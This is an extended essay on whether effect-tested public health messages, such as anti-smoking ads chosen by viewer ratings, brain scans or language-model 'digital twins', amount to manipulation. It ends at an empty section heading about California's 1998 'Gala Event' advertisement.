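# Testing Public Health Messages for Effect: Do Good Aims and Accurate Content Keep Persuasion from Being Manipulative?

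## How health messages are tested and when influence counts as manipulation

Public health agencies try to get smokers to quit, parents to vaccinate their children and drivers to stay sober. Often their only tool is a message, such as a leaflet, television spot or text. Staff usually draft several versions, try them out on a sample of the audience and release the one that does best, a practice called pretesting. An effect-optimized message is one chosen over its rivals because it scored best on a measure of changed belief, intention or behavior. Beneficent optimization is choosing messages this way for the good of the audience itself.

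Most of this looks like ordinary diligence, and few people object to it. But companies that sell soap and soft drinks test their advertising in much the same way, and many people call advertising manipulative. If health agencies are doing something different, it is presumably because they mean well, or because what they tell people is true, or both. It isn't obvious that good intentions and accuracy, even together, are enough to keep a message from being manipulative.

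### How a campaign gets made

A standard manual for this work is *Making Health Communication Programs Work*, which the National Cancer Institute, the US government's cancer research agency, first printed in 1989 and later revised. Planners first research who their audience is, what these people already believe and what obstacles they face. They use this research to write a strategy, from which they draft "message concepts," rough statements of what the campaign might tell people. They take the concepts to focus groups, whose members often rank them from most to least compelling and explain why. Only then do writers and designers produce a draft leaflet or film, which they also pretest. After release, staff track who saw the material and how people reacted. They then evaluate whether the campaign achieved its goals and use the findings in the next round.

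In 1996, for instance, the Institute wanted Americans to appreciate medical research more. Staff took ideas about progress, benefits and hope to focus groups and wrote five slogans based on how participants talked about research. Interviewers then stopped shoppers in malls and asked for their reactions to the slogans. "Cancer Research: Because Lives Depend on It" won and became the theme.

The technique came from advertising, where agencies call it copy testing. Bill Novelli, a co-founder of the public relations firm Porter Novelli, described how it was adopted for health messages in an article that PSA Research hosts. Two federal health institutes, including the National Cancer Institute, formed a working group to design a standard test for public service announcements, the unpaid health spots that stations broadcast. Some members wanted a new method built for health, while others wanted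 to buy a commercial test and adjust it. The commercial test was far cheaper, so the group hired McCollum/Spielman, a research company in Great Neck, New York, and the Health Message Testing Service began.

The company invited 100 people in each of four cities to judge new television and radio programs, without telling them that it was testing the advertisements. They watched four variety acts, with a break in the middle for seven consecutive spots, including the health message. About half an hour after first seeing the spots, they listed the ones they remembered and wrote down the main idea of each. Then they saw the test messages again, scattered through a situation comedy, and answered questions about whether they believed the health message, whether it concerned them, and what they liked or disliked in it. The test produced standard scores for attention, communication of the main idea,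 and believability.

Much of what producers learned this way was mundane. For example, about half the viewers of one spot on sensible weight loss doubted the presenter because they found it hard to believe she had ever been overweight. Bratic, Greenberg and Petersen (1981), in *HMTS*, make the modest claim that a producer who tests a rough version can fix its weaknesses while there is still time and money.

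Researchers compared the features of 58 announcements with their test scores. Straightforward presentation of facts was associated with better recall of the main idea, while emotional appeal was associated with higher believability. The five most believable spots all made moderate or heavy use of emotion. This correlation comes from a small set of spots that the researchers had already judged effective, so it is weak evidence. Still, a producer who kept picking the most believable spot would probably have come to rely more on emotion without intending to.

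### What a test can measure

"Pretesting" covers measurements of quite different things, and for the ethics of the practice the differences matter a good deal.

Comprehension tests check whether people understand a message. An American food safety brochure used the line "Keep hot foods hot, keep cold foods cold," but pretesting showed that readers with low literacy did not know what to do or which foods it referred to. Rewriting the line until they understand it makes them better able to decide for themselves.

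People can like a message and still miss its purpose. Pretest readers of a brochure about AIDS research studies were grateful for it and moved by it, but none noticed that it was meant to get people to consider joining a study. The National Cancer Institute still advises planners to measure liking because research has found it to be a leading indicator of success, which makes it a rough proxy for the outcome that matters.

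Another measure is perceived message effectiveness, the audience's own ratings of how convincing a message is or how much it would influence them. The Institute had women from five ethnic groups pick out the most and least persuasive of ten messages about mammography. In *Avoiding the Boomerang*, Fishbein, Zimmer and colleagues collected judgments of 30 antidrug announcements from 3,608 students. Researchers disagree about whether such ratings predict a message's actual effect on people.

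Actual message effectiveness is the change a message causes in beliefs, intentions or behavior, and measuring it requires a comparison. In a 1999 project, researchers sent smokers birthday cards and newsletters tailored to each person's ethnicity, gender and readiness to quit. Of the smokers who got only these mailings, 33 percent quit, compared with 13 percent of those who got only a prompt from their health care provider. In another group, which got the mailings plus telephone counseling, 19 percent quit. It is odd that smokers given more help quit less often, and this is a reason to treat the numbers with caution, but quitting is the right kind of outcome to measure if the aim is fewer smokers.

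Only tests of perceived or actual effectiveness select messages for their influence on people. A planner who picks the clearest leaflet may end up with one that influences nobody, but picking the leaflet with the highest quit rate means choosing it for its influence, whatever its other qualities.

For a long time, pretests were too crude for this to matter much. The Institute warns that they cannot guarantee persuasion or behavior change, or show that booklet A is 2.5 percent better than booklet B. But an agency that can send competing texts to thousands of patients and count who turns up for the appointment can detect small differences in how well each text works.

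### Informing, persuading, manipulating and coercing

The National Cancer Institute and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention define health communication as the study and use of strategies "to inform and influence individual and community decisions that enhance health." The definition combines informing and influencing, but either can happen without the other.

Informing means giving people a balanced picture of the evidence so that they can decide, without steering them toward a particular decision. A doctor who lays out the benefits and harms of a screening test, and would be content with either choice, is informing. Persuasion uses reasons to influence people toward a particular belief or action. Communication researchers often use the word more loosely, for almost any deliberate and successful attempt to change minds through communication when the audience has some freedom in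 the matter. For the stricter sense, McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, borrows a definition of rational persuasion from the philosophers Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas. Under this definition, the persuader changes someone's attitude only by giving reasons for the change, the person changes because of those reasons, and the persuader intends all of this.

That definition doesn't require the reasons to come as an argument. McKenna's example is a film of a factory farm with hardly any narration, which seems to give viewers reasons to think factory farming is wrong even though nobody states them. The same could be true of a film of a smoker using an oxygen tank. So emotional messages are not automatically manipulative.

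*Between Reason and Coercion* (Blumenthal-Barby, 2012) describes the scheme that bioethicists have mostly used, which counts irresistible threats as coercion, reason and argument as rational persuasion, and everything in between as manipulation. A health officer who threatens an unvaccinated patient with jail is using coercion. Health messages rarely do that, so the main question is where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. The scheme defines manipulation too broadly because, as Blumenthal-Barby points out, it would count a professor who offers extra credit for attending a lecture as a manipulator.

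### Four accounts of manipulation

Philosophers have tried to do better, but they still disagree. In *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, De Marco and Davies announced a 2026 issue that presents two competing new theories. Four more authors are due to comment in March 2027. Four accounts matter most for health messages.

One view defines manipulation by its effect on a person's reasoning. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), held that coercion takes away a person's options, while manipulation perverts the way the person reaches decisions or forms preferences. Blumenthal-Barby distinguishes two kinds of influence. The first bypasses reasoning, often without the person noticing, as when someone hears that 86 percent of people wear seat belts and buckles up without thinking about it. The second counters reasoning, and people usually notice it, as when a boss declares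 a day for wearing "I got my flu shot" stickers and an employee feels pressured to get the shot. Blumenthal-Barby would rather not call these cases manipulation, because doing so condemns them before anyone has looked at the details.

Bypassing is harder to define than it seems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that if it means cutting out deliberation altogether, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, then guilt trips and emotional blackmail don't count as bypassing. If it means hidden influence, then nagging and peer pressure don't count, since everyone can see them happening.

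In *Manipulation* (2025), Noggle defines manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake into the target's mental states. The mistake can be a false belief or an emotion that is out of proportion. Suppose a flu poster shows a young man on a ventilator, and every word on it is true. If it works by making healthy twenty-five-year-olds far more frightened than their risk warrants, it has still introduced a mistake.

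Trickery accounts focus instead on the influencer's honesty. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), argued roughly that, without special justification, it is wrong to get someone to act by leading them to expect something in return that they won't get. A clinic does this if it promises a follow-up call from a nurse to everyone who comes in for a shot, without intending to make the calls. *Interpersonal Manipulation* traces a wider version to Noggle's 1996 work and then rejects it. In this version, the trickster tries to get someone to violate what the trickster takes to be the norms for belief, desire or emotion. A campaigner who sincerely shares the exaggerated fear she spreads isn't tricking anyone in this sense.

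Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, gives the account of manipulation that poses the most trouble for message testing. *(Online) Manipulation*, published in the *Review of Social Economy*, sets two conditions. The manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method reveals to them any reasons they have for doing so. Suppose an agency has a leaflet that explains how nicotine patches ease withdrawal, and a catchy jingle. It runs the jingle because the jingle brought more calls to the quitline. On Klenk's view that is manipulation, and running the leaflet for the same reason would be too.

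Klenk applies this to well-meaning planners. Officials who design choices for people's own benefit may care a great deal whether those people have good reasons to act, but they don't care whether they influence people by showing them those reasons, because some other method works better.

### The argument against picking what works

Klenk's account yields a short argument against effect-optimized health messages.

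1. A health agency tests several messages and runs the one that moves the most people.
2. People may move because a message showed them a reason, or because it frightened, flattered or shamed them. The score comes out the same either way.
3. So the agency picks the message because it works, whether or not it works by giving reasons.
4. Picking a message on that ground shows no respect for the audience's reasoning.
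5. Influence that shows no respect for the audience's reasoning is manipulative.
6. So the message is manipulative.

The opening steps are hard to deny, and the National Cancer Institute comes close to stating step 3 itself. In its advice on catching an audience's attention, it lists fear, sentiment, humor, good feeling and plain facts as options, then asks, "What will work best?" Planners who follow this advice choose plain facts for the same reason they would choose humor, because they expect them to work best.

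But the Institute also tells planners to make messages accurate and never to skip review by a technical expert. An agency could go further by discarding every draft that fails to give the audience a reason and using the scores only to choose among the rest. It would then be odd to call the agency indifferent. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) suggests a comparison that would help here, between the method somebody chose and the method they would have chosen in order to reveal reasons. If the two coincide because the agency made sure they would, step 3 seems to fail.

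Selecting messages for influence can favor those that give reasons. In the Institute's mammography groups, messages that seemed to tell women what to think offended them, and explanation and encouragement did better. But Klenk thinks a message can be manipulative even if what influences people happens to be a good reason. He discusses the philosopher Moti Gorin's case of a politician who offers voters sound arguments only because sound arguments happen to win elections, and thinks the politician is still manipulating them. This is the hardest part of the view to accept, since the voters got what an honest candidate would have given them. Anyone who thinks manipulation must do something to its target will prefer Noggle's account, reject step 5, and ask what mistake the message caused.

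Manipulation is not wrong by definition. Klenk suspects that it is often permissible and gives the example of parents with young children, though this example may not reassure adults targeted by a health campaign.

Any wording of a message will influence people one way or another, but that alone doesn't justify choosing the wording whose influence helps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a crowded subway car. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door.

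Two other replies are more serious, and the first is that the aim is good. Klenk argues that a good aim doesn't affect whether influence is manipulative, since people manipulate for good ends as well as bad. Blumenthal-Barby notes that the controversy persists even when everyone agrees with the goal. A good aim might still excuse manipulation or change what an audience is willing to accept, but those are different claims and need separate support.

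The other reply, that the content is true, doesn't rule out manipulation, because people can manipulate by choosing which facts to present. McKenna describes a historian who presents only facts, in a neutral tone, but selects them to make a favorite figure look good. The historian is plainly being manipulative. Health agencies also select facts. The Institute advises planners to cut whatever the audience doesn't need in order to make necessary decisions or take the desired action, including, for example, research uncertainties. For readers with limited literacy, it has planners ask which points will "predispose and enable" the reader to act. This is reasonable because people who struggle with every word can't use a long leaflet. But a leaflet written this way can be entirely true and still leave out a fact that would have changed a reader's mind.

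### Four questions for any tested message

The word "manipulative" won't settle much while its definition is in dispute. It is more useful to ask four questions about each case.

A stop-smoking campaign mostly benefits the smoker. With other messages, it can be less clear who benefits, even when no one has bad motives. The 1996 slogans promoted cancer research, which benefits the public and is also what the National Cancer Institute exists to do.

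Anyone drawn to the mistake account needs to know what people believe after seeing a message, and checking each sentence for accuracy won't show that. Somebody has to find out what people think their risk is after they have seen the poster. Guttman, Lev and Khazen, in *Ethical Issues in Health Communication in Clinical and Digital Settings*, report a view among scholars that risk messages must avoid exaggeration and show people how to cope with the threat. Audience tests could check whether a message does both.

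On Klenk's account, whether a health message is manipulative depends on what the agency measured when selecting it. A message chosen because it improved comprehension can therefore differ from one chosen because it raised clicks or quit rates, even if the words are identical.

An endorsement test means asking whether well-informed members of the audience, who know how the agency chose the message, would accept being influenced in this way. Pretesting is no substitute for this. The shoppers who reacted to slogans in 1996 helped to pick one, but nobody asked whether they minded the method. Knowing about the method isn't enough either, since a guilt trip can work on someone who recognizes it.

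Endorsement is also hard to measure, because it can depend on which true description of the influence a person hears. Blumenthal-Barby imagines a surgeon who quotes survival rates instead of death rates so that a patient will consent to an operation. The patient may well object if told that the surgeon chose the figures to make consent more likely, but may approve if told that the surgeon wanted to avoid frightening them and thought the operation fitted their values.

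## Anti-smoking advertisements chosen by viewers' ratings and by brain scans

An agency with six draft anti-smoking advertisements can rarely afford to air them all and count how many people quit, so it asks a sample of smokers to rate them. Neuroscientists have proposed instead scanning smokers' brains while they watch the advertisements and choosing the one that produces the most activity in a particular brain region.

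An agency would use either method to get people to stop smoking, and could apply both to equally accurate advertisements. So if choosing by brain scan seems more troubling than choosing by ratings, neither the aim nor the accuracy of the content can explain why.

### What viewers rate

Perceived message effectiveness covers two kinds of rating. In the first, which researchers call message perceptions, people judge the message itself. One established scale asks how much they agree with six statements, including "This message is convincing," "This message is informative" and "This message grabbed my attention."

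In the second kind, people judge what the message does to them. The University of North Carolina (UNC) scale has three statements. One is "This message discourages me from wanting to smoke." The other two are that the message makes smoking seem unpleasant to the rater and that it worries the rater about the health effects of smoking. Researchers call these answers effects perceptions. On both scales, people answer from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

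A smoker can think an advertisement is superbly made and still have no intention of quitting because of it. A rating's meaning also depends on whom the rater has in mind. In *The perceived effectiveness of persuasive messages*, Dillard and Ye (2008) asked 155 students and 100 people from the wider community whom they had thought of while judging messages. Most had thought of more than one person or group, and the more they thought of, the higher their ratings. Someone who calls an advertisement effective may mean that it would work on a teenage cousin. The UNC statements avoid this ambiguity by referring to "me."

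In *Incremental criterion validity of message perceptions and effects perceptions*, Baig, Noar and colleagues (2020) compared the two kinds of rating in a trial with smokers from the San Francisco Bay Area. For three weeks, staff put messages on the sides of participants' cigarette packs. Some participants got facts about chemicals, such as that cigarette smoke contains formaldehyde, which causes throat cancer, and others got requests not to litter. At the last visit, 703 smokers rated the messages on both scales. They also reported how much they had noticed the messages, how often in the past week they had put out a cigarette early or gone without one, and whether they had stopped smoking for a day or more in an attempt to quit.

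The two kinds of rating were strongly correlated (0.82, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). When the researchers separated them statistically, message perceptions were associated with how much attention smokers paid to the labels, while effects perceptions were associated with how much they thought about the harms of smoking, whether they intended to quit, and all three quitting behaviors. Baig and colleagues suggest that people who design anti-smoking messages should concentrate on effects perceptions. But the smokers gave all these answers at one visit, so someone who had cut down that week for other reasons could easily have looked at the pack and agreed that the message discouraged them from smoking.

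### Whether ratings find the better advertisement

The usual argument for trusting ratings is that they correlate with persuasion. In 2007 the communication researcher James Dillard and two colleagues averaged 40 of these correlations and got 0.41. People who rated a message highly also tended to hold the attitudes and intentions it recommended, and Dillard's team concluded that ratings were useful for planning campaigns. But the causation could run the other way, with people rating a message highly because they have already changed their minds. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* tested both directions, starting with two data sets on messages that use fear, and the analysis favored the view that the rating comes first.

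The best evidence of this kind comes from a trial of "The Real Cost," a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) campaign to keep teenagers from vaping. In *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness*, Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 1,514 American adolescents to watch the campaign's advertisements or control videos. The participants watched three videos at each of three visits over three weeks. They answered questions about how susceptible they were to vaping at each of those visits and at a fourth.

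By the fourth visit, the adolescents who had seen the campaign were less susceptible to vaping than the others. They had also given its advertisements higher ratings at the first visit, and those ratings predicted susceptibility at every visit. In their statistical model, Ma and colleagues could attribute the campaign's whole effect to effects perceptions.

Daniel O'Keefe, another communication researcher, argues that most of the evidence for ratings doesn't show what an agency wants to know: which of two messages will change people more. A correlation across people shows which people will change more. In a 2020 essay, he uses invented numbers to show that ratings can predict one without predicting the other at all. In this version of one of his examples, five smokers see each advertisement.

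| | Ratings by five smokers | Effect on the same five | Average rating | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement A | 90, 80, 70, 60, 50 | 85, 75, 65, 55, 45 | 70 | 65 |
| Advertisement B | 85, 75, 65, 55, 45 | 90, 80, 70, 60, 50 | 65 | 70 |

For each advertisement, smokers who give higher ratings change more, and the correlation across all ten smokers is 0.94. But an agency that chooses by average rating will pick A, even though B is the better advertisement.

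O'Keefe suspects that ratings often depend more on the raters than on the messages. A smoker who has already set a date for quitting might find anti-smoking advertisements persuasive and later quit, while a committed smoker might find the same advertisements stupid and keep smoking. Ratings would then predict quitting even if the advertisements had no effect. Several findings fit this explanation. For instance, people who have had the HPV vaccine rate messages promoting it more highly than people who haven't.

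In 2018, O'Keefe had gathered 151 comparisons between pairs of messages to see how well ratings do at the agency's actual task. The higher-rated message was more effective in 58 percent of them, which was statistically indistinguishable from chance. In 35 studies where he could compare messages' rankings by rating and by measured effect, the average correlation was about −0.05, effectively zero. Other researchers published replies, including Joseph Cappella, who defended ratings as reliable, valid and efficient. Researchers have used many different rating questions, so a better scale might do better than 58 percent, but defenders would have to show this by comparing messages.

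Commercial advertisers seem to have the same trouble. In *Predictive validity of evidence-based persuasion principles*, copy testing correctly predicted which of two advertisements more people would remember the next day in 59 percent of cases, and expert judgment did so in 55 percent. Remembering an advertisement is only a proxy for being persuaded by it.

"The Real Cost" trial compares messages, so it counts as evidence by O'Keefe's standard, but it is only one comparison in which the higher-rated videos were also the more effective ones. Telling a national campaign's advertisements from control videos is also easier than choosing among six serious drafts. Ma's team assigned the videos at random but could not randomize how teenagers rated them. Teenagers already set against vaping may have rated the advertisements highly and stayed uninterested in vaping for the same reason, so it is hard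 to know how much of the effect was due to their perceptions of the advertisements.

A smaller experiment on the same campaign had a more mixed result. In *Comparison of Message and Effects Perceptions*, Rohde, Noar and colleagues (2021) showed 557 young adults either advertisements from "The Real Cost" or information-only ones from the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. The FDA's advertisements scored higher on message perceptions (3.82 against 3.29) and on effects perceptions (4.13 against 3.82). Their viewers also thought vaping somewhat riskier than the other group did, but the two groups' intentions to vape were nearly identical (1.59 and 1.58). Both groups had so little intention of vaping that there was hardly any room for a difference. Still, a planner who chose by these ratings would have dropped the information-only advertisements and gained a small change in belief but no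 detectable change in intention.

### How much a weak test is worth

It is easy to work out what an agency gains from a test that is right 58 percent of the time. Call the chance of picking the better of two advertisements *h*, and the difference between their effects *d*. An agency that tosses a coin gets the better one half the time, so on average it gets the worse advertisement's effect plus half of *d*. An agency that tests gets the worse advertisement's effect plus *h* times *d*. Subtracting one from the other gives

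expected gain over a coin toss = (*h* − 0.5) × *d*.

If one advertisement would bring a quitline 6,000 calls and the other 4,000, *d* is 2,000 and a coin toss yields 5,000 calls on average. Choosing by ratings, with *h* at 0.58, adds an expected 0.08 × 2,000, or 160 calls, about a sixth of the 1,000 that a perfect test would add. The 58 percent may be a lucky result, so the true gain could be zero. It could also be larger than the formula suggests if raters do better when one advertisement is far superior to the other.

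The other term, *d*, also tends to be small. A review of 1,149 studies covered 30 common choices in message design, such as whether to stress what people gain by acting or what they lose by not acting. On average, these choices made little difference to persuasion.

Pretesting can still work. In a later paper, *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, O'Keefe compared effect sizes within 317 studies and found that messages' relative effects on attitudes and intentions closely resembled their relative effects on behavior. An agency could therefore show each draft to a different random group of smokers and measure their intentions afterward, without asking anyone to judge the draft. If it can count what people do, as researchers who texted patients about flu shots did, it doesn't need a proxy.

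The weakness of ratings is reassuring on Noggle's account of manipulation, because an agency that can barely tell which message works won't get much better at causing mistakes by consulting them. It isn't reassuring on Klenk's account, because an agency that picks whatever it believes will work, without caring why, is just as indifferent to its audience's reasons when its test is useless.

### Choosing by brain scan

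The brain-scan research began partly from dissatisfaction with ratings. The neuroscientist Emily Falk, then at the University of Michigan, worked on the best-known study with Elliot Berkman and Matthew Lieberman. *From Neural Responses to Population Behavior* (Falk, 2012) describes it as a direct comparison of self-reports and brain activity as predictors of a message's success. The researchers recruited 31 heavy smokers who strongly wanted to quit. Each watched ten television advertisements, from three campaigns, inside a functional MRI scanner, which tracks blood flow in the brain as an indirect measure of neural activity.

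The researchers chose in advance to examine part of the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead. Earlier work had linked activity there to whether people change their behavior after seeing a persuasive message. After the scan, the smokers ranked the advertisements by expected effectiveness and by how much they liked them, and rated each one on ten statements. One statement was "This ad motivates me to quit," so the survey covered how the smokers thought the advertisements affected them as well as their opinions of the advertisements.

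All three campaigns told viewers to call the National Cancer Institute's quitline. The team measured success by comparing the number of calls in the month before and the month after each campaign aired. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Small “Neural Focus Groups” Predict Anti-Smoking Ad Campaign Success*, the smokers rated Campaign B highest, then A, then C. They found C annoying, and industry experts disliked it too. Yet C produced the largest rise in calls, followed by B and then A, which matched the ranking based on activity in the chosen brain region.

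The result is striking, but the evidence is thin. Three campaigns can come in only six orders, so a method with no predictive power would get the order right one time in six. The ratings were also partly right, since they put B above A. The bigger problem is that each media market saw only one campaign. Falk, Berkman and Lieberman note in their supplement that the campaigns did not rotate among markets. Calls rose by 2.8 to 32 times, and some of that range may reflect differences between the markets or in how often the stations ran the spots. The team also checked several other brain regions, including areas for vision and movement, and activity in those did not match the order of the calls. That makes it less likely that Campaign C simply excited the whole brain, but it does not address the differences between markets.

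A second study, from 2016, compared far more messages. According to Penn Today, a University of Pennsylvania publication, Falk's team scanned 50 smokers from Michigan while they looked at 40 anti-smoking images, including some that the FDA was considering for cigarette warning labels. The team then used activity in the medial prefrontal cortex to predict how people responded to the same images in a campaign of 400,000 emails. Brain activity improved on predictions from self-reports, and the best model that combined the two accounted for 65 percent of the variation in response. Activity in this region predicted responses to images that made a strong negative case against smoking, but not to neutral images of similar composition.

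The smokers' own opinions were useful here, unlike in 2012, and they were useful again in later research by Bruce Doré, Falk and colleagues on an email campaign by the New York State Smokers' Quitline. The Society for Neuroscience's *Brain Imaging Predicts Response to Public Health Campaign* (2019) reports that a pathway between the amygdala, which is sensitive to emotional content, and part of the prefrontal cortex predicted how well graphic messages did. But smokers' reports of which images made them want to quit, a form of effects perception, also identified the images that got likely smokers to click for more information.

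In one study of online anti-smoking banners, choosing by brain scan would have favored calmer banners over more frightening ones. Schmälzle, Cooper and colleagues (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Online Messages for Promoting Smoking Cessation Resources*, studied banners from EX, a national campaign to help smokers quit. Banners that evoked more of the brain activity patterns associated with negative emotion or vividness got fewer clicks. The smokers' own reports showed a similar pattern.

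*Brain activity explains message effectiveness* (2025), the largest test so far, pooled raw data from 16 imaging studies. Falk led the team with Christin Scholz and Hang-Yee Chan, and its members included Cooper and Coronel. The data cover 572 people and 739 messages, including health campaigns, crowdfunding appeals and film trailers. Messages that produced more activity in brain regions that process rewards, and in regions that people use to think about themselves and others, tended to be more effective, both with the people scanned and with large audiences outside the scanner. Brain activity also added information about a message's wider success that the scanned people's self-reports lacked.

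This analysis supports Falk's earlier claim that scans can pick up something ratings miss. It gives less support to the more exciting 2012 story, in which the scans were entirely right and the viewers were wrong. The researchers told Dolan (2026), in *Neuroimaging data reveals a “common currency” for effective communication*, that the effect on large audiences was small, with a standardized difference of 0.22. By the usual conversion that is a correlation of about 0.11, so brain activity accounts for roughly 1 percent of the variation in success. The strength of the link also varied by type of message, and the Annenberg School for Communication's *Brain Activity Reveals What Makes Persuasive Messages Stick* says the data can't yet explain why. The analysis is also not an independent check, because its co-authors had run all 16 experiments.

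In Scholz's study, activity in brain regions linked to emotion predicted how well messages did with large audiences but not how they affected the people in the scanner. Scholz suggests that emotional reactions vary less from person to person, so they generalize better to a large audience. If that is right, an agency that uses scans to choose national messages may be selecting partly for emotional pull, even when the people it scans report no particular effect.

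### Predicting the ratings with a language model

Brain scans are expensive, and surveys take time. A cheaper possibility is to have a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text, predict people's ratings. Han, Devkota and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins*, with 301 American smokers aged 18 to 30 who were trying to quit or planned to within a month.

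The smokers had each rated ten messages from a pool of 124, producing 3,010 sets of ratings. Some messages suggested distractions from a craving, while others encouraged people to notice the craving and let it be. Smokers rated, among other things, a message's wording, how much it would help them cope with an urge, and how much it would help them quit or cut down. For each smoker, the researchers gave a model a profile, including age, smoking habits and motivation to quit, along with seven of the messages and the smoker's ratings of them. The model then predicted the smoker's ratings of the other three. Han's team calls a model with this kind of personal information a digital twin.

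The best twins predicted the exact rating on a five-point scale 49 percent of the time for wording, 45 percent for coping and 49 percent for quitting. When the researchers collapsed the scale into negative, neutral and positive, the figures rose to 75, 66 and 70 percent, but this three-way task is easier than it sounds because most ratings in the data were neutral or favorable. Without the smoker's past ratings, the same models never exceeded 39 percent, and conventional statistical methods peaked at 38 percent.

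An agency that wants a shortlist may not need perfect predictions. The team also had the models choose the best 5 to 25 messages from the pool. Human raters scored these selections higher than random ones, and within half a point of the best possible selection.

Newer models may predict better than the 2025 models used in the study. A larger sample would also help, since everyone in this one belonged to an online market research panel. But human inconsistency limits how accurate the predictions can be. In earlier work on similar tasks, people who answered the same questions twice gave the same answers only about 81 percent of the time.

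A more basic limit is that the twins predict ratings, and Han's team acknowledges, citing O'Keefe, that ratings may not capture what a message does to behavior. Even a twin that predicted ratings perfectly would pick the more effective message only as often as the ratings do, and an imperfect twin will usually do worse. Suppose a twin picks the message people would rate higher 75 percent of the time, the ratings favor the more effective message 58 percent of the time, and the two kinds of error are unrelated. The twin then picks the more effective message when both steps are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.54 (0.75 × 0.58 + 0.25 × 0.42). In the quitline example, that reduces the expected gain from 160 calls to 80.

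### What viewers can object to

Lieberman said that the 2012 study was "bypassing people's self-reports" to reach a kind of hidden wisdom in the brain. Bypassing the opinions of 31 people in a laboratory doesn't mean that the advertisement bypasses the reasoning of people who see it on television, though the word is alarming to anyone worried about manipulation. A smoker who wants to quit, sees a free number and calls it has acted for a good reason, no matter how the agency chose the advertisement.

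The two methods differ morally in whether viewers' objections can affect the agency's choice. A viewer who rates an advertisement can mark it down because it exaggerates, talks down to smokers, or gives them no reason to act, and enough low ratings will keep it off the air. A viewer in a scanner can think an advertisement is dishonest and still help get it chosen if it activates the relevant part of her brain.

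The agency also can't learn from the scan why the advertisement works. Falk said after the 2012 study that the brain seemed to pick up on important features of the advertisements, "but we're not sure what these features are yet." The agency therefore can't say whether the winning advertisement gives people a reason to quit, and if it runs the advertisement anyway, it comes very close to the indifference that Klenk describes. High activity in the medial prefrontal cortex may be a sign that viewers have found a reason, because the region helps people gauge how valuable or relevant information is to them. But the same region is active when people think about themselves or guess at other people's thoughts, and the researchers who did the pooled analysis warn that a scanner is not a mind-reading tool.

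So ratings have an advantage over scans, but that advantage is easy to exaggerate. A light smoker might come away from an advertisement convinced that she will probably be dead within five years. She would then honestly and strongly agree that it discourages her from smoking. Her rating depends on her own judgment, which the advertisement has distorted. On Noggle's account this is manipulation, and the advertisement gets a high rating because of it.

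The agency's choice of ratings also matters. The scale for message perceptions at least includes questions about whether a message is informative and convincing. The UNC scale leaves those questions out, and a viewer could agree with all three of its statements because a photograph is revolting. Baig's and Rohde's teams both recommend effects perceptions because these ratings track outcomes more closely. That is sensible if the goal is prediction, but as ratings get better at predicting influence, they include less of the viewer's opinion about whether the message should have that influence.

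Defenders of brain scans could add, correctly, that people who rate an advertisement as likely to influence them have not thereby consented to it. Consider a mother who smokes and watches an advertisement in which a small girl asks whether her mom will be at her wedding. The mother may strongly agree that it makes her want to quit, and also think that a government agency has no business using her children against her. The UNC scale includes her prediction about herself but has no place for her objection. The people who rate an advertisement are also a small fraction of those who will see it. If O'Keefe is right that the most favorable raters are those already about to quit, their approval is a poor guide to what committed smokers would accept.

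But this reply shows only that ratings fall short of an endorsement test and that brain scans fall further short, and both problems are easy to address. A survey that already asks whether a message discourages people from smoking can also ask whether they would mind being shown it because it scored well. Scanned smokers can answer that question too, since those in the 2012 study filled in a long questionnaire after their scans. An agency could then use scans only to choose among advertisements that viewers had no serious objection to. It would lose little by asking, since scans and self-reports together usually predict better than either alone.

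It is hard to defend letting the scan overrule the viewers without finding out why the two disagree. Lieberman came close to recommending this when he said he would spend his money on the advertisements that activate the region most. Campaign C annoyed people. If that was because it kept repeating a phone number, the extra calls are well worth the annoyance, but if people felt that it was trying to trick them, a rise in calls wouldn't show that they were wrong.

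Digital twins raise a similar but milder difficulty. A twin's score predicts a judgment that nobody has made. A prediction based on seven similar messages may be good enough for another message about distracting yourself from a craving. But if a new draft is offensive or misleading in a way that none of the seven was, the prediction would have little basis. Han's participants could also comment on the messages they rated, and an agency that replaced them with twins would no longer receive such comments.

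The best defense of choosing advertisements by brain scan is that most of the smokers in these studies wanted to quit. To join the 2012 study, they had to be enrolled in a program to stop smoking and score above 9 out of 10 on a measure of their intention to quit. Such a smoker might well tell the agency to use whichever advertisement gets her to call for help, regardless of her opinion of it. But the same television advertisement also reaches smokers who don't want to quit, and they have given no such permission.

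## The defense from good purpose and a Californian anti-smoking advertisement

In June 1998 California's Department of Health Services released a television advertisement called "Gala Event." A handsome man in a tuxedo catches a beautiful woman's eye at a party and lights a cigarette. The cigarette goes limp, and she walks away. The same thing happens to three more men. A narrator says that medical researchers now believe cigarettes are "a leading cause of impotence," and the advertisement ends with the words "Cigarettes. Still think they're sexy?"

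The California Department of Health Services aimed the advertisement at men between 18 and 30. Fujinaka reports in *California Department of Health Services, Tobacco Control Section* that the department's director, Kim Belshé, said warning such men about their health later in life had done little to make them quit, and that warning them about their sex lives might be "more powerful." So the department chose the theme for its expected effect, and its purpose was to stop people from smoking. People usually defend such advertisements by saying that their purpose is good.

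### What viewers could learn, and what they could get wrong

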